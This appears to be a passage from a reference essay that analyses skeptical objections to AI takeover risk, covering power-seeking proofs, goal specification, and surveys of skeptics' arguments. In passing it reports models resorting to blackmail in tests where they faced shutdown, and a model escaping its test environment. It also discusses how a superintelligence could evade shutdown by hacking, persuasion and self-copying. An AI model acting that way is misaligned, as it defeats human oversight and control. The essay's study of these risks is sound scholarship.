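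He compares this to money. More of it would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. An AI with several goals might likewise want power but not be willing to do whatever it takes to get it.

The comparison is fair, but it assumes that an AI would give human interests enough weight, which people worried about AI doubt. Thorstad's later paper, *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), describes two ways it might not. An AI might care far too little about people losing control, or it might care so much about something else that a feasible amount of it would outweigh the loss. The second could happen without obviously monstrous values. If an AI counts human disempowerment as −1,000 and each extra problem it solves as 1, then by its own values, solving 1,001 problems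 would justify disempowering everyone. Thorstad thinks nobody has given good reason to expect values this badly wrong, though he accepts that training will produce some unintended goals.

He also examines attempts to prove mathematically that AI systems would seek power. The best known is by Alexander Turner and colleagues, who showed in 2021 that for most ways of assigning rewards, agents do better by keeping their options open. Suppose a patient agent must choose once between switching itself off and entering a building where it can settle in either of two rooms. The three outcomes are scored 3, 2 and 1, which can be done in six ways. Switching off gets the top score in two of them, so the agent stays on in the other four.

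Thorstad replies by replacing the off switch with "Dreamland", a place the agent can never leave and where it can only do harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has three states, there are five possible outcomes, and the best one lies in Dreamland three times out of five. By the same count, most agents would choose to count sheep forever. Turner and colleagues could accept this, but then the danger would have an easy technical fix. They could instead say that a clever agent would see little difference between Dreamland and being off, but then they could no longer rely on counting outcomes.

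This is a strong objection to the counting, because the result depends on how the modeler divides up the world. Developers may not find Dreamland a satisfying solution, since they want systems that do useful work. But that reply doesn't answer Thorstad's other point, that counting the values an agent might have had doesn't show which ones it is likely to have, because designers choose the training and the system learns from it. For example, Thorstad prefers helping an old lady across the street to robbing her, and that preference isn't a matter of luck.

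In the 2024 paper, Thorstad finds a complaint in Loosemore and in Müller and Cannon that he calls the "wise fool problem". The complaint is that theorists imagine an agent wise enough to overpower humanity but model its mind with simple reinforcement learning, which psychologists consider a badly incomplete picture of human thought. He adds that a simple scoring rule in training doesn't imply a simple mind, because a system may need complex internal processes to score well. That counts against both Dung's suggestion that the scoring rule determines the goal and the idea of a machine single-mindedly pursuing its reward, though it doesn't show that the complex mind would be kind.

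The 2026 paper comes closest to the programmed-goal objection. Thorstad says it is easy to see how rewards could go badly wrong if people had to "hard-code" them as simple instructions, such as curing cancer as fast as possible. He sees no reason to assume that a superintelligence would need such instructions. To test this, he gave GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, that aim and asked whether it would infect everyone with tumors to speed up research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

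The answer shows that the model recognized a bad plan when Thorstad described one. It is poor evidence of how a system would act while pursuing a goal if nobody had pointed out the flaw in its plan, and other models have resorted to blackmail in tests where they faced being turned off. Thorstad's case is better where he asks for evidence that training will produce goals bad enough to cause a catastrophe, though he doesn't try to show that it won't. Asking for evidence is enough to answer worried people who say they have proved their case, but a government deciding how cautious to be also has to consider how likely they are to be right.

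### The test statement and the stability of goals

Müller and Cannon agree with something close to the first half of the test statement, that the danger argument assumes a machine with one programmed goal. They write that the orthogonality thesis requires objectives that "are given to the system" and stay stable however intelligent it becomes. But a goal can be given through training as well as code, and their argument depends mostly on the goal being stable. They offer no support for the second half, that nobody would build such a machine, and they warn that people might design a capable system badly.

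A commenter in the LessWrong thread came nearer to the statement, saying that an AI with an explicitly coded goal is possible "but not the only kind", and that risk arguments seem to cover only systems whose explicit goals stay stable as the systems improve themselves. Someone replied that this is the design people understand, and that other designs have their own dangers. The first commenter answered that people who understand only one design shouldn't generalize from it. Both have a point, but the first commenter is asking for a better argument about other designs, which is a substantive critique even if such an argument exists.

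Häggström would probably group the second half of the statement with Pinker's remarks, as a failure to see how hard it is to give a machine good goals. Thorstad would treat the statement as a sound reply to the argument for AI risk that starts from badly coded instructions, and then ask what the other arguments show. If skeptics replaced "programmed" with "stable", they would have an objection that Häggström takes seriously and admits he can't fully answer.

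## Swoboda and colleagues' analysis, which leaves the objection out

Müller, Cannon, Häggström and Thorstad argue in philosophy papers, but most people who doubt AI risk do so in interviews, opinion pieces and social media posts. People who warn about AI, by contrast, have written books and journal articles that others can test. In January 2025, Swoboda and colleagues, seven researchers who mostly work in philosophy, complained that academics had hardly examined the doubters' popular arguments, and named Müller and Cannon's paper as an exception.

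The complaint is largely fair. Baum and Yampolskiy classified skeptics' arguments but gave most of them only a few sentences each. There are a few more exceptions than the paper suggests, though. It doesn't cite Loosemore's long 2014 critique, and it cites Thorstad only for a blog post about distraction, although he had also written about whether AI would seek power.

Swoboda and colleagues collect remarks from the media, turn them into numbered premises and a conclusion, and ask whether the premises are true. They don't attribute the resulting arguments to anyone, and say they care more about finding a plausible line of thought than about reporting each critic exactly. They don't consider motives, so their method can't show that an objection is a rhetorical move. It also can't easily show that an objection is a misreading, because the argument they test is a reconstruction. They treat every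 argument as a possible substantive critique, which none of the earlier surveys did consistently.

### Distraction, frailty and checkpoints

According to the distraction argument, talk of extinction draws attention away from harms AI already causes. In Swoboda and colleagues' reconstruction, such talk has four effects: it increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, helps companies steer discussion toward the future, and leads politicians to write laws for AI that doesn't exist yet. They ask whether each effect is real, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether the effect would distract anyone.

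Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but Swoboda and colleagues think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the funding and the worry about AI. In 2024 California's governor signed bills about deepfakes and vetoed one about catastrophic risk, the reverse of what the distraction argument predicts. Swoboda and colleagues call the argument's claims "largely unsupported". That seems right on this evidence, though a few examples can't show that no attention shifted, and they accept that some tradeoffs may exist.

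People who make the argument from human frailty say that AI threatens humanity only in combination with failings such as greed and carelessness. They conclude that society needn't spend much on studying superintelligence, because it already has reasons to reduce those failings. Swoboda and colleagues reply with a dilemma, in the best of their three analyses. If "frailty" has a narrow meaning, some disasters don't require it, since unconnected researchers could each act sensibly and still produce results that are dangerous in combination. If it covers every decision that turns out badly, the claim is true by definition and doesn't help anyone decide what to do. They accept that reducing human failings would prevent many serious harms, but not that this makes research on extreme scenarios unnecessary.

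Under frailty, Swoboda and colleagues include the remark that AI systems could do serious harm by doing what people told them to do instead of what people should have told them to do. This is the King Midas problem, which people worried about AI risk usually raise.

According to the checkpoints argument, people will have several chances to stop a dangerous superintelligence. They can decide not to build it, keep control of the resources it needs, avoid automating the whole economy, keep it away from weapons, and switch it off. Swoboda and colleagues doubt that any checkpoint would work once the system exists, because it could hack, persuade people and copy itself. They say that deciding not to build it is more promising, but that people would have to recognize the danger beforehand and cooperate. When the Future of Life Institute, where one of the paper's authors works, called for a six-month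 pause in 2023, no leading laboratory joined.

### Why the objection is missing

Swoboda and colleagues say they chose the three arguments they believe are most popular and that there are others, but they didn't count how often each is made. Nearly all the remarks they cite date from 2023 and 2024, when journalists were asking whether the new warnings about extinction deserved so much attention. None of the three arguments depends on how a machine gets its goals. In the checkpoints argument, skeptics even grant for the sake of argument that a superintelligence could have goals that conflict with human values.

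Swoboda and colleagues quote Melanie Mitchell's remark to El País. They turn her complaint that existential threats take attention away from more important things into the distraction argument, but they don't discuss her doubt that a superintelligence would be indifferent to human values.

The test statement fits the scheme only in part. The scheme has no place for the claim that the danger argument assumes a machine with one programmed goal. The claim that nobody would build the machine belongs with the decision not to build a superintelligence, where Swoboda and colleagues quote Steven Pinker's advice about a doomsday computer, "don't build one". Their reply, that developers who can't recognize a dangerous system in advance may build one without meaning to, works against both Pinker's advice and the test statement's prediction.

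Swoboda and colleagues begin their summary of the case for AI risk with the claim that people find it difficult to specify exactly what they want an AI to do, which they illustrate with King Midas. They then describe instrumental goals, rapid self-improvement, resistance to correction, and a system too clever for humans to stop. The programmed-goal objection targets the first step. A skeptic who thinks nobody specifies a modern system's goals would object to it, but Swoboda and colleagues present it without testing it.

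The journal Ethics and Information Technology published the paper in November 2025. Swoboda and colleagues name the same three arguments in the published abstract.

### Three other recent classifications

The objection isn't rare. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) used several language models to extract arguments from episodes, dated 2018 to March 2026, of the Lex Fridman podcast, an interview show with many guests from AI. The models grouped the optimistic arguments about existential risk by the mechanism they rely on. The table gives some of the results, and its last column is original to this reference.

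| Optimistic mechanism | Arguments | Closest match |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution gave humans a drive to dominate, but people design AI, so it lacks one | 6 | Programmed-goal objection |
| A truly intelligent system would weigh many goals and not pursue one to catastrophe | 4 | Programmed-goal objection |
| The disaster story needs engineers brilliant enough to build the AI but too stupid to define its goal | 1 | Programmed-goal objection |
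| The danger is human misuse, because AI has no will of its own | 8 | Human frailty |
| The real harms are social and economic, and already here | 4 | Distraction |
| People can oversee AI and shut it down | 4 | Checkpoints |

The pieces of the objection account for 11 arguments, more than the closest match for any of the three arguments Swoboda and colleagues analyze. The numbers are small and come from one podcast, and newspapers may quote different people. The groups also overlap, since the claim that AI has no will of its own is close to Jerry Kaplan's version of the objection. Still, an academic looking for common skeptical arguments could easily have found this one.

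Koçak and colleagues place parts of the objection under the question of whether people can engineer motivation, alignment and control. They treat this as a disagreement about causes and effects, and don't judge who is right or why people make the claims they do. One pessimistic argument in their catalog shares the optimists' premise that evolution gave living things the instinct for self-preservation. Its conclusion is that an AI's instincts will depend on how people design it, which makes self-preservation a safety problem.

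Swoboda and colleagues compared an argument of LeCun's with one of Yampolskiy's and found that the basic disagreements were about how gradually AI will improve and whether people could recover from its failures. Neither disagreement depends on whether an AI's drives have to be programmed in.

*AI Survival Stories*, by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, classifies the ways humanity might survive instead of the objections to AI risk. In its four stories, science can't produce extremely powerful AI, people ban it, its goals keep it from destroying humanity, or people reliably detect and disable the dangerous systems. The programmed-goal objection comes closest to the third story. But the objection is that an argument assumes a programmed goal, which is a criticism of the argument and not a way of surviving. Cappelen and colleagues want skeptics to explain how humanity will survive.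 That is useful to ask, but a critic can find a flaw in an argument without having a forecast.

Cappelen and colleagues expect conflict because of competition between companies, not because of a hand-written goal. They say AI systems "do not form goals at random", because companies want AI workers that promote the company's success, and companies compete with one another. Alexander Kruel used a similar premise to argue that the market would select for AI that does what people want. Cappelen and colleagues conclude that it would select for AI that serves some people against others. This falls well short of showing that AI would destroy humanity, since human employees also work against rival firms, so much of the case rests on a further claim that AI and people will compete for resources and control. In a reply to critics, Cappelen and colleagues add that at least one of them takes talk of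 AI goals literally and thinks that current language models already have beliefs, desires and intentions.

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI for unstated assumptions, but they didn't classify skeptics' objections. They found that many papers define AI by comparing it with humans or by supposing that it will become conscious. One author expected AI to develop motives once it became aware of its "own mortality", which is almost the opposite of assuming a programmed goal. Searle's complaint about consciousness fits papers that expect AI to become conscious better than it fits Bostrom.

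### The objection as numbered premises

None of these classifications tests the programmed-goal objection step by step. The following reconstruction uses Swoboda and colleagues' method but is original to this reference:

1. The argument for AI risk works only if the dangerous system has a single final goal that programmers wrote into it.
2. Nobody will build a powerful system with such a goal.
3. If an argument works only for systems that nobody will build, it gives no reason to fear the systems that people will build.

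**Conclusion:** The argument for AI risk gives no reason to fear the systems that people will build.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and premise 3 is hard to deny. Premise 2 is close to true of leading systems if "goal" means a final goal written by hand. So the objection depends mostly on premise 1, which claims that programmers have to write the goal and that there has to be only one.

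Swoboda and colleagues' summary helps with the first of these claims. They say that an AI would probably adopt instrumental goals such as self-preservation "independent of our inability to correctly specify" its objective, so no programmer has to supply those goals. But they use bad specification to explain why the system would do something harmful in the first place. Without it, they need another reason to expect a harmful goal.

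In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study systems that pursue a fixed objective which scores outcomes, rather than one that scores actions directly, for instance by how well they imitate a person's. The objective only approximates what people want, and it may come from code or from data such as human choices between pairs of answers. They prove that, under certain conditions, a capable enough system will cause a catastrophe unless people supply an impractically large amount of information about their preferences.

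A toy example, much simpler than their proof, shows why ability matters. Suppose a weak system can carry out 10 plans, all familiar to the people whose judgments trained it. A strong system can also carry out 990 plans that nobody has thought of, and the learned objective gives those plans roughly random scores in the same range as the familiar ones. The highest-scoring plan then has a 99% chance of being unfamiliar. Marklund and colleagues assume that most possible outcomes are much worse for people than the present, so such a plan would probably be bad. A clumsy system is safer because, for example, a program that managed an electricity grid and acted at random would struggle even to get a software change accepted.

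The same paper counts against the claim that there must be a single goal, because one of its examples is a coding agent whose objective could combine test results, human ratings and a written list of principles.

Premise 1 is therefore false as written, but Marklund and colleagues' proof assumes that the system chooses whatever plan scores highest, which skeptics can dispute. They say their results apply to any objective that the industry's current methods produce, but a trained model may not pursue the objective it was trained on. Language models also begin by imitating human writing, a kind of training that the proof doesn't cover, though developers later add training on outcomes.

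Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, makes the best recent case that language models don't pursue objectives in this way. He argues that living things have goals of their own because they must keep themselves alive and natural selection shaped them to do it. A language model produces text for people and takes its goals from their prompts. It also absorbs human values from human writing, and he thinks it couldn't be intelligent without them. A mind with no sense of what matters would have to consider an unmanageable number of possibilities, which philosophers call the frame problem. He concludes that the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to language models.

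The frame problem is a good reason to expect capable systems to know what people find relevant, but a weaker reason to expect them to act on what people value. Walsh's point about poorly thought-out prompts still applies. Heylighen accepts part of this, since he says the real challenge is to make sure language models apply the values they have learned. He also describes alignment as programming an AI so that its values match humanity's, and cites Russell, whose assistance games don't work that way.

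Skeptics can make a better argument by dropping both the programmer and the single goal:

1. The argument for AI risk works only if the dangerous system pursues some outcome so persistently that it would overpower people who got in its way.
2. Nobody will build such a system, because training doesn't produce that kind of persistence.
3. If an argument works only for systems that nobody will build, it gives no reason to fear the systems that people will build.

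**Conclusion:** The argument for AI risk gives no reason to fear the systems that people will build.

Many people who worry about an AI takeover could accept this version of premise 1, at least for that scenario, though it doesn't cover terrorists who use AI as a weapon. The argument now depends almost entirely on premise 2, which is a forecast about training, so nobody can refute it by quoting Bostrom. In its favor, a model that takes its goals from prompts may have no reason to resist anyone once its task is over, and models misbehave in tests only some of the time. Against it, companies train agents to finish long tasks despite obstacles, and one OpenAI model has already broken out of its test environment to pursue an assigned goal.

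"Nobody" is also a strong claim to make about every developer and every future training method. LeCun, for one, wants to replace language models with systems that pursue built-in objectives. A careful skeptic would make the more defensible claim that such a system is unlikely. The skeptic would then conclude that the argument gives little reason for fear, but a small chance of permanently losing control could still justify expensive precautions.
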